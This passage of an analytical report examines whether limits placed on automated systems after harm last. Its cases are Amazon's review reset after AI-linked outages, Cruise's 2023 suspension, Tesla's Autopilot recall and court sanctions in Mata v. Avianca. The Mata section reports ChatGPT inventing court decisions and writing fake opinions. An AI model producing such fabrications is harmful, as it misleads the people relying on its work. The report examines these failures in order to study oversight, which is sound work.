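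Nolan's report also contains evidence that careful review is worthwhile. The evaluation organisation METR found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a prominent automated coding test. Senior staff appear to do more of the repair work. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30 per cent of senior engineers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17 per cent of junior engineers. These are engineers' own estimates, and the junior engineers may have missed errors that senior ones noticed.

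Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units facing more "Sev2" incidents each day, which need a rapid response to prevent an outage. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes a long-serving employee who called the workload "untenable". Amazon disputes that the job cuts increased outages. If the engineers are right, understaffing is another possible explanation for failures that the briefing note partly attributed to AI, and it would also have left fewer people to review the code. However, the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, and Amazon has not published how many senior engineers left. The arithmetic above therefore illustrates how the pressure works but does not measure it at Amazon.

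### After the 90 days

If the reset began around the time of the March meeting, it was due to end in June. No public information shows whether Amazon extended it, made the two reviews permanent, replaced them with automated checks or let them lapse. It is even harder to establish what happened to the senior sign-off rule, because Amazon does not accept that it introduced one.

Companies seldom announce that an internal procedure continues, so the lack of public confirmation is only weak evidence that Amazon dropped the checks. Without that confirmation, though, this case cannot count as a lasting limit on AI autonomy. The reset had an end date from the start, so Amazon would have had to make a new decision to keep it. Only Amazon can say which checks are in force now, and even Amazon cannot report on a full year until March 2027. It also has the figures that would show whether the checks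 worked: the numbers of severe incidents and deployments before, during and after the reset.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that before the outages, Amazon's leaders had set a goal for 80 per cent of developers to use AI every week and tracked adoption closely. This target worked against the reviews, because it increased the amount of AI-assisted work to check. In April the retail division was still monitoring monthly adoption, according to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*.

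In May Amazon closed KiroRank, an informal leaderboard employees had built to rank one another by how many tokens they used (the units of text a language model processes). Some had set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb it. Treadwell told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", and said the leaderboard had created extra costs. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* still reported the 80 per cent target. Amazon had meanwhile moved to a measure called "normalized deployments", meant to count useful AI-generated code.

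Amazon went further in new guidelines for software engineers, which it circulated in September and published on 27 October, according to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*. The memo describes it as "a finding, not a failing" when an engineer's work does not benefit from current AI tools. The company kept usage figures as signals and did not cap token use. It is unclear whether the 80 per cent target is still formally in place.

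These changes may reduce the pressure to use AI where it does not help, but they do not count as corrective tightening. Amazon said it made them because of cost and misleading measurements, not outages, and an agent may do as much on its own under the new guidelines as before.

In March 2026 Marc Brooker, a vice-president at AWS, discussed with SE Radio (2026) how faster code generation moves the bottleneck to design and testing. He proposed that engineers write explicit specifications that software can turn into both code and tests, so that teams need not depend on line-by-line review. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) in July that the ability to review and check code was becoming more important. The two views are compatible if people concentrate on what automated tests miss. Neither man tied his view to the March outages, so there is no sign yet that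 the corrections made Amazon more willing to give AI autonomy.

Amazon is as eager to work quickly as before. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook for an era when AI writes the code*, describes an AWS team called Velocity Labs that took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

### Other employers

The accounts of Amazon's outages do not name another large employer that adopted a senior sign-off rule in response. Others may have one that isn't public, since Amazon's own became known only through leaked documents. In response to the outages, Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends that companies require senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customers. This is narrower than a rule for every change by a junior engineer and would take less of senior engineers' time. The paper presents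 Amazon's additional reviews as fact, without mentioning that Amazon denied introducing them.

Other employers had a clearer reason to drop usage rankings too, because they are billed for tokens every month. Meta reportedly stopped a similar leaderboard, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, and Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget by the end of April. Even Lukasz Olejnik, the security consultant whose post about Amazon's meeting drew a warning from Elon Musk, told Rogelberg that he was not arguing against deploying AI, which he expected every company to do anyway. He objected to "speed for its own sake".

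## Cruise: a driverless permit suspended in 2023

Self-driving cars help show whether corrections last longer when an outside authority imposes them. Unlike Amazon, which can drop an internal review without telling anyone, a taxi company cannot restore its own suspended permit.

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the employee who was supposed to watch the road had been looking at her phone. Uber halted its tests everywhere, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber returned to public roads that December, in Pittsburgh, with two employees in each car and at first only in daylight and at low speed. Two years later it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving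 company.

The governor's suspension applied only to Uber. In the month Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a paid taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs, near where Herzberg died.

### The permits Cruise held

Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016, needed permission from two state agencies to carry paying passengers without a driver. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use, which it calls deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the passenger service. Its November 2020 rules for driverless taxis require companies to send it every collision report they send to the DMV.

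In August 2023 the CPUC approved *Resolution TL-19145*, which let Cruise expand its paid driverless service in San Francisco. In its request for a rehearing (SFCTA, 2023), the city complained that driverless cars had impeded firefighters and other first responders more than 50 times by 7 August, in some cases by driving over fire hoses, and that the commission had attached no conditions to address this. About a week after the approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. All of this happened before the crash that made Cruise notorious.

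### What the car did and what Cruise disclosed

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car's software had not detected her there. Clearing the road after a crash is usually sensible, but here the car did it without a person checking first.

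Cruise told its regulators about the collision the next day but left out the dragging. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed the DMV and the Highway Patrol ended at the car's first stop. A Cruise employee who phoned the CPUC said only that the car had stopped immediately on impact.

Cruise gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, a more confusing account. Cruise staff tried to show NHTSA the whole video that morning, but a technical fault kept the part with the dragging from playing, and nobody from Cruise described it aloud. They sent NHTSA a complete copy the same day, but the written report Cruise filed that afternoon omitted the dragging, as did its update of 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a report of 3 November, a month after sending the footage.

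The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, which its order does not name, and obtained the full video on 13 October. The CPUC had asked for footage on 5 October. It learned from the DMV on 11 October that a longer video existed, and received it on 19 October. Cruise claimed in a blog post on 24 October that it had "proactively shared information" with all three agencies. CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) called this claim misleading. Each agency had a rule requiring Cruise to report, but the two state agencies learned from other officials what was missing.

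### The suspension and its two grounds

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver, so its cars returned to an earlier stage of supervision. Cruise's CPUC passenger licence lapsed automatically with the DMV permit. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date and left it to Cruise to satisfy the department that it had fixed the faults. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country.

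The DMV gave two main reasons. The car's attempt to pull over suggested that Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and the company had misrepresented safety information. The department listed these as separate violations, but it is hard to tell whether either alone would have led to the suspension. On 3 October the DMV knew that a Cruise car had run over a pedestrian, and it left the permits in place. Over the following days it learned both that the car had dragged her and that Cruise had not mentioned this.

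The other consequences are easier to separate. Newsday reported that within about a month of the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update meant to keep them stationary after a collision of this kind. This is a narrow limit on autonomy because it removes one thing the car used to do on its own, and it matches the failure almost exactly. The fines were all for what Cruise had told officials.

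| When | Who acted | What they did | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended both driverless permits | The crash and the withheld facts |
| November 2023 | Cruise | Recalled 950 cars for new software | The crash |
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 penalty | Withholding information |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty, two years of extra reporting | Incomplete crash reports |
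| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine, prosecution deferred for three years | A false report |

The fines add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist (2024), but the settlement did not restrict the company's use of driverless cars.

The CPUC described its $112,500 fine as the maximum. It fined Cruise $7,500, the daily limit under one section of the state's utilities code, for each of the 15 days Cruise stayed silent. The commission's earlier ruling had also cited a section that allows up to $100,000 per offence, and had raised the possibility of counting each day as a separate offence. Cruise first offered $75,000. Claims Journal (2024) reports that it raised its offer to $112,500 after a CPUC judge asked why it should not pay that amount. The commission rejected calls to conduct its own independent investigation.

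NHTSA's *Consent Order* came closest to supervising how Cruise ran its cars. Every 90 days the company had to report where its cars drove, how many miles they covered, which traffic laws they broke and how it had changed their software. It also had to disclose any benchmarks it thought would require it to shrink its operations. But Cruise chose those benchmarks itself, and the order did not oblige it to put a driver in any car. The order also left open a separate NHTSA investigation into how the cars drove.

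### General Motors gives up

The suspension was still in force in June 2024, when the CPUC gave no date for restoring the passenger permit. GM put another $850 million into Cruise that month. Mathews (2024) writes in Fortune that GM's executives kept saying for more than a year that the robotaxis would soon be back on the streets.

On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. The suspension had lasted more than 13 months, long enough to pass the twelve-month test. The regulator had not relaxed the suspension, which ended because the company left the business. GM's exit also left NHTSA's reporting duties with little purpose less than three months after the agency had imposed them.

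GM said it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis because of the time and money needed to expand the business and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". It did not mention the crash. *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024) reports that GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, and GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by restructuring it (GM, 2024). GM's reasons are believable, but the suspension probably made both problems worse. Cruise kept spending without driverless fares, and the market became more competitive largely because Waymo grew while Cruise was off the road.

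GM moved Cruise's engineers to Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system, which steers while the driver watches the road. In practice, GM went back from driverless cars to cars that need an attentive driver, although it still described the move as a step towards fully autonomous personal vehicles.

### Waymo's growth

The penalties applied only to Cruise. On the day of the suspension, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated San Francisco's call for the CPUC to reverse its "unlimited expansion" of driverless cars. In March 2024, five months after the crash, the CPUC instead allowed Waymo to expand into Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco.

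Waymo gave about 700,000 driverless rides in 2023, or roughly 13,000 a week. By May 2024 it was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, and in 2026 it was giving more than 500,000, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as the year before.

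Waymo's fleet grew more slowly than its number of rides. A recall in February 2024 covered 444 cars, roughly the whole fleet, and one in December 2025 covered 3,067. By October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, which also reports a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Both targets are plans described by unnamed people, so the current fleet is the firmer figure. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, which total a little over 3,600 before counting the smallest markets and are consistent with a fleet of about 4,000.

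In 2023 Waymo's driverless taxis served mainly Phoenix and San Francisco. In September 2026 Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The total is 15 in later reports. Waymo's cities include San Francisco, Austin, Houston and Phoenix, the four where Cruise ran its service at its height.

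A rival therefore took over Cruise's share of the business, and the driverless taxi industry as a whole grew. Waymo now has about four times the number of cars that Cruise recalled. Tesla, Zoox and Motional are also expanding. These totals cannot show whether the industry would have grown even faster without the suspension.

The robotaxi business also stayed in California under the state's permit system. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, about 357,000 a week. That may be as much as 70 per cent of Waymo's national total. Nearly half the miles carried no passenger, so ride counts understate how much Waymo's cars drive, and miles are the better measure of crash exposure.

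### School buses and a fix that may not have worked

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

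Waymo finished updating the software across its whole fleet on 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before it filed the recall on 10 December. The recall fixed a fault but did not reduce what the cars could do without a person, or restrict them to school holidays or streets without buses.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. It had found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

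NHTSA's statement shows that the fix did not end the violations, but they may still have become rarer. Suppose the cars passed 10 stopped buses in the three months before the fix and 15 in the nine months after it. Most of the incidents would then have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had halved. If the fleet also grew, the rate per mile would have fallen further. NHTSA has not published the numbers that would settle this. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the total is hidden. Waymo's figure is also incomplete, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees and reports it.

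NHTSA has a separate open investigation into a January 2026 incident in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents, is also examining the school bus problem. None of these federal steps suspended Waymo's service.

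Waymo restricted its own cars in two cases, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a news aggregator's summary and a weaker source than the others. After an empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026, Waymo removed high-risk roads from its service areas while it worked on a technical fix. It also restricted motorway driving after cars entered closed construction zones. Both restrictions limit autonomy because they reduce where a car may go on its own. The flood restriction is meant to be temporary, and Waymo can lift it when it judges the software good enough.

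The aggregator also describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and drove on after a remote employee wrongly confirmed that no children were present.

California treated Cruise much more harshly than federal regulators treated Waymo. Cruise's car dragged a woman beneath it, while the child in Santa Monica suffered minor injuries. Waymo also filed its own recall and is not accused of concealing the school bus violations. The DMV could suspend a state permit overnight, whereas NHTSA mainly investigates defects and checks whether recalls fixed them. The DMV also has no authority in Texas and Georgia, where the school bus violations were reported.

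### A reporting rule that loosened

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued on 29 June 2021, required makers and operators of self-driving cars, and of driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, to report specified crashes. The April 2023 version, which applied to Cruise, gave a company one calendar day after learning of a crash to report what happened before, during and after it. The company then had to file an update on the tenth day, and another in any later month after it learned something materially new. NHTSA can fine a company for each day it fails to comply.

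The order doesn't restrict any cars, but a regulator that learns of a crash within a day can ask for the video while the company still has it. In Cruise's case, the order also gave officials a charge they could prove from documents. Whether a car is safe enough for public roads is a matter of judgement, but anyone could see that the report omitted the word "dragged".

NHTSA loosened the order in 2025. From June, companies had five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and they had to report minor crashes of self-driving cars only if property damage exceeded $1,000. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that were notable only because a car needed towing. It said the changes would reduce unnecessary paperwork. Cruise would still have had to report its crash, because a pedestrian's serious injury remains reportable. But the changes make minor crashes harder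 to track over time, since a fall in reports after June 2025 could result from either the new threshold or better driving.

California has added duties for driverless cars in the same period. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, allows police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, starting in July 2026. It also requires companies to direct their cars away from an emergency within two minutes of an official request. This emergency rule addresses the complaints San Francisco made before the October crash more directly than the crash itself. In April 2025, the DMV proposed regulations that would let it restrict a company's fleet size, area or speed without suspending the whole permit. The proposal would also allow driverless heavy trucks on California's roads, which the existing rules prohibit.

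### Did the careful firm win?

Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as a case where a more careful company outlasted its less careful rivals. Waymo did outlast both Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise. Waymo also says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, based on its own comparison.

These companies differed in their owners' willingness to fund them as well as in safety. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, had no crash like Uber's or Cruise's, but it closed in 2022 because its owners did not want to keep paying for it. Alphabet has kept funding Waymo, even though the division that contains Waymo and several smaller ventures lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. A careful company whose owner was less willing to cover losses might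 have closed.

The DMV stopped Cruise, which customers and investors had not done by themselves. It used existing powers, under regulations that already listed unsafe performance and misrepresentation as grounds for suspension. This partly supports the reactive brake view, since within weeks of a serious harm Cruise faced a limit it could not lift. But the same system had let Cruise expand that summer, over the city's objections and with dozens of incidents on record. The permits made the correction fast and durable once the agencies knew the facts, but they did not prevent the earlier over-delegation.

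Other firms may have learned from Cruise to be candid more than to be cautious. Every fine was for an omission or a false report, so a competitor could avoid such fines by reporting its crashes in full, without limiting its cars' autonomy any further.

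## Tesla: the 2023 recall of Autopilot

Tesla could sell Autopilot without the permits that Cruise needed from two state agencies to run driverless taxis, because a person still sits behind the wheel. Autopilot steers a car within its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. The driver must supervise it at all times, with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and take over when it cannot handle a situation.

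Drivers may rely too much on Autopilot, for example by reading messages while it steers. This depends largely on the driver, but Tesla decides how strictly the software checks for it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States to tighten those checks. It sent the new software over the air, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

### The crashes behind the recall

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) begins its chronology on 13 August 2021, when NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, switched on. This is good evidence that crashes prompted the recall, but the recall came 28 months after the investigation opened, whereas California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits.

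NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Thirteen of these collisions were fatal, killing 14 people. Another 145 cars left the road on wet or slippery surfaces. The other 111 left the road after drivers had accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering, usually while the cruise control kept the car moving.

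Investigators had enough data from 109 of the collisions to work out how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of these it was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 for ten seconds or more, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Of the drivers in 135 crashes, 82 per cent did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, yet these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for paying attention. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y in Virginia drove at highway speed into the side of a lorry that was turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

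These figures describe how people crashed and give little information about how often they did. Tesla largely learns of a crash only when an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in about 18 per cent of crashes reported to police. Tesla's published crash rates typically count the same kind of crash, so they leave out most minor ones. NHTSA based its finding on the pattern of avoidable collisions, and that pattern cannot show whether people crashed more often with Autopilot than they would have without it.

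Tesla and NHTSA also disagreed about what had gone wrong. In the filing, Tesla wrote that in certain circumstances its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", and that the driver remains responsible for the car. It recorded nine warranty claims that might be related, and said it had agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla calls the recall voluntary on its page for owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*.

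NHTSA put more of the blame on the design. It found Tesla an outlier among the makers it compared, because Autopilot was easy to switch on and could do a lot but had weak checks on the driver. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, then switched its own steering off if they persisted. The rivals NHTSA tested paused their steering and resumed it afterwards. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much. In both accounts, some drivers stopped watching. If the design encouraged this, as the comparison with other makers suggests, extra warnings would deal with only part of the problem.

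### What the update changed

Tesla began sending out the update on or shortly after 12 December 2023. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five changes and the problem each was meant to solve.

| Problem | Change | Effect on the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers did not notice that the steering had switched off | A single pull of the stalk starts Autopilot, and overriding the steering then cancels the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably | Warns; the driver can switch it off |
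| Autopilot works away from motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and other controls | Warns |
| Drivers stopped paying attention soon after starting Autopilot | More monitoring in the first moments | Warns |
| Drivers repeatedly ignored the checks | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera | Limits use |
| Alerts were small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher, on the Model 3 and Model Y only | Warns |

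Strictly speaking, the suspension is the only limit on autonomy. It applies to particular drivers after repeated failures and extends an existing penalty, under which a driver who ignored every alert lost Autopilot for the rest of the trip. For all other drivers, the car's capabilities did not change.

The recall did particularly little to limit Autopilot's use away from motorways. In the filing, Tesla says Autosteer is designed and intended for controlled-access highways, unless it is working with a separate city-streets feature. Tesla could have stopped it from starting anywhere else, but chose to check drivers more strictly as they approached traffic controls. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Controversy Continues After Software Update* (2023) quotes a journalist who tested an updated car and found that it still steered itself through San Francisco and drove through stop signs.

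A warning that gets drivers to pay attention reduces the car's autonomy, even though the software is just as capable. Whether the recall tightened limits on autonomy for most drivers therefore depends on how they responded to the warnings.

### Crashes in updated cars

NHTSA opened a follow-up query on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation, to determine whether the recall update was adequate. It had already counted 20 crashes in updated cars, all of the types it had identified before the recall. Nine cars had hit something ahead, six had lost grip and five had drifted after the driver overrode the steering. The document that opened the query lists no injuries.

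Twenty crashes in about four and a half months is fewer than five a month. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same types in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. This rough comparison seems to favour the update, but Tesla released it in stages, so many cars did not have it for part of the period. NHTSA also called the count preliminary. The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it reduced the rate.

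Mileage data would help to settle this. In a letter of 6 May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update, as well as the number of suspensions and the number of cars with the optional single pull switched on. NHTSA could use the mileage to calculate crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on, but it has not published such a calculation.

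The letter contains other reasons for doubt. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's test centre could not find a difference in when warnings began before and after the update, though this is weak evidence about cars whose camera can see the driver. The single pull was off by default in cars that received the update, and testers found that they could change the setting while driving. Philip Koopman, an engineer specialising in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" there was much analysis to show that the changes would improve safety.

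By May 2024, Tesla had also adjusted the sensitivity and timing of one of the recall's changes, the extra monitoring that follows the start of Autopilot. NHTSA did not specify whether this made the checks stricter or looser, but it raised the change under the heading of whether the remedy was permanent. Car makers can revise a remedy installed over the air as easily as they installed it.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 per cent, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The recall therefore passes the twelve-month test on paper, but these reports do not track whether later software kept each of the five changes.

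As of November 2026, there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed the follow-up query or taken it to the next stage. If the query is still open, it has lasted longer than the 28 months of investigation that led to the recall.

### Learning the timing of the reminders

After the update, safety regulators received an unprecedented number of complaints about excessive warnings, according to Quartz. Some owners said that checking a mirror triggered the warnings. The complaints suggest that the new checks constrained drivers, though a check that warns drivers for using a mirror is also a poor measure of attention.

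The best evidence on how people adapt to reminders predates the recall. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 people who had never used a system like Autopilot. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while cameras recorded their eyes, hands and other activities. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, which monitored attention only by detecting slight turns of the steering wheel.

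The drivers covered a little more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary by IIHS, the insurers' research institute that led the study, compares the first week with the fourth. Initial reminders rose by 26 per cent per 1,000 miles, while warnings that escalated fell by 64 per cent, because drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before the alarms became louder. They also spent more time around the alerts looking away from the road or doing something else, so the fall in escalated warnings did not mean they had become more careful.

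IIHS is cautious about what this means for safety. Long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, so drivers who respond faster may be somewhat safer, even if they look away more often. About half the warnings went to drivers who had at least one hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect it.

The study gives some idea of what the later week-long suspension could achieve. Sixteen warnings escalated to a lockout, 12 of them from one driver, who would probably have been suspended. The other four lockouts came from three drivers, each with at most two, who would not have been suspended unless Tesla also counted their frequent warnings.

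IIHS also worked on a study of 29 people driving a Volvo with a similar system. Partway through, Volvo improved the system's attention reminders. People who drove after that change were still distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time they used the system. Unlike the earlier drivers, they did not become more distracted in the second half of their month in the study, so the stronger reminders may have helped a little. But the researchers had also started recruiting people who did more motorway driving, so they could not attribute the difference to the software.

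These are small samples, and neither study tested the 2023 update. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 users before the recall and found that drivers became complacent with experience. The interviews also suggest that some drivers fixed weights to the steering wheel so that the sensor would register a hand. A cabin camera makes this harder, which is a reason to expect better results from newer cars than from those Mueller and colleagues studied.

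### Looser supervision in Full Self-Driving

Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable system that follows a route, changes lanes and drives on city streets. Tesla says a driver must still supervise it. NHTSA's follow-up query on the recall excludes FSD, so Tesla could change how FSD checks on drivers without altering the product under review.

In mid-2024 Tesla stopped requiring people using FSD to tug the wheel regularly, provided the cabin camera could see that they were watching the road. This may not have made driver monitoring less strict. The IIHS results show that tugging the wheel is a weak sign of attention. A camera that follows the driver's eyes could be stricter as well as less annoying, which may have made it reasonable to drop the tugs.

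When asked on social media in December 2025 whether the latest version of FSD let drivers text, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. Most American states ban texting at the wheel, and the recall two years earlier had aimed to keep drivers' eyes on the road. Musk's remark concerned FSD, so it did not formally undo the remedy for Autopilot, but drivers who use both systems may well carry habits from one to the other.

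Tesla then removed the driver from some cars. On 3 September 2026 it put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger could not take over. Tesla has told NHTSA that it plans to add vehicles and locations gradually. It runs the service as a taxi business, and the recall never covered these cars, but the company has moved towards less human supervision since 2023.

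### The investigations that followed

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the Cybercab the day the service started, to examine how Tesla had certified a car without manual controls as meeting federal safety standards. The inquiry mainly concerns whether some of those standards apply, not how well the car drives. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA has yet to decide whether to investigate.

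FSD has drawn two larger inquiries. One began in October 2024, when NHTSA started looking into four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 the agency moved this inquiry to a more advanced stage to assess whether FSD detects when its view is poor and alerts the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). This stage often comes before a recall and covers about 3.2 million cars, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

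The other inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations. It initially covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Drivers and others had reported cars running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent that December, NHTSA asked Tesla for data on how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

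Tesla can keep selling and updating FSD during an inquiry, and an inquiry can end without any restriction. In April 2026 NHTSA closed its investigation of a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, after Tesla improved the software's ability to detect obstacles such as gates on its own. The incidents had caused minor damage and no reported injuries, so a restriction would have been hard to justify.

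Outsiders cannot easily judge from the crash records how well the 2023 correction has held. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal filings that November, although redactions limit what the public can learn from them. A system that was reported to be on may not have caused the crash. The count also combines Autopilot with FSD, so it does not show how many of the crashes involved the system Tesla recalled.

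## The courts: sanctions and disclosure rules for fabricated citations

A lawyer who uses AI to write a brief is responsible for its contents, much as a driver using Autopilot is responsible for the car. In American federal courts, this duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, and a judge can sanction, or penalise, a person who signs without checking. The rule long predates chatbots, but in effect it requires a person to approve AI research before it is used in a filing.

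In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline over a metal serving cart that he said had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. His lawyer could not practise in the federal court that took over the case, so a colleague signed the filings while the first lawyer kept writing them, according to Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, reports that the first lawyer did the research with ChatGPT because the firm had only a limited subscription to a legal database. The chatbot supplied at least six court decisions that did not exist, complete with quotations, and neither lawyer checked them.

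When Avianca's lawyers and Judge P. Kevin Castel questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that they began to admit the truth only on 25 May 2023, after Castel had ordered one of them to explain why he should not be sanctioned. On 22 June Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a total of $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

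Rule 11 limits a penalty to what is needed to deter the offender and others in a similar position, so Castel meant the $5,000 partly as a warning to other lawyers. But he did not object to their using AI, and Castel (2023) began his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* by observing that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool.

### Why lawyers trusted the chatbot

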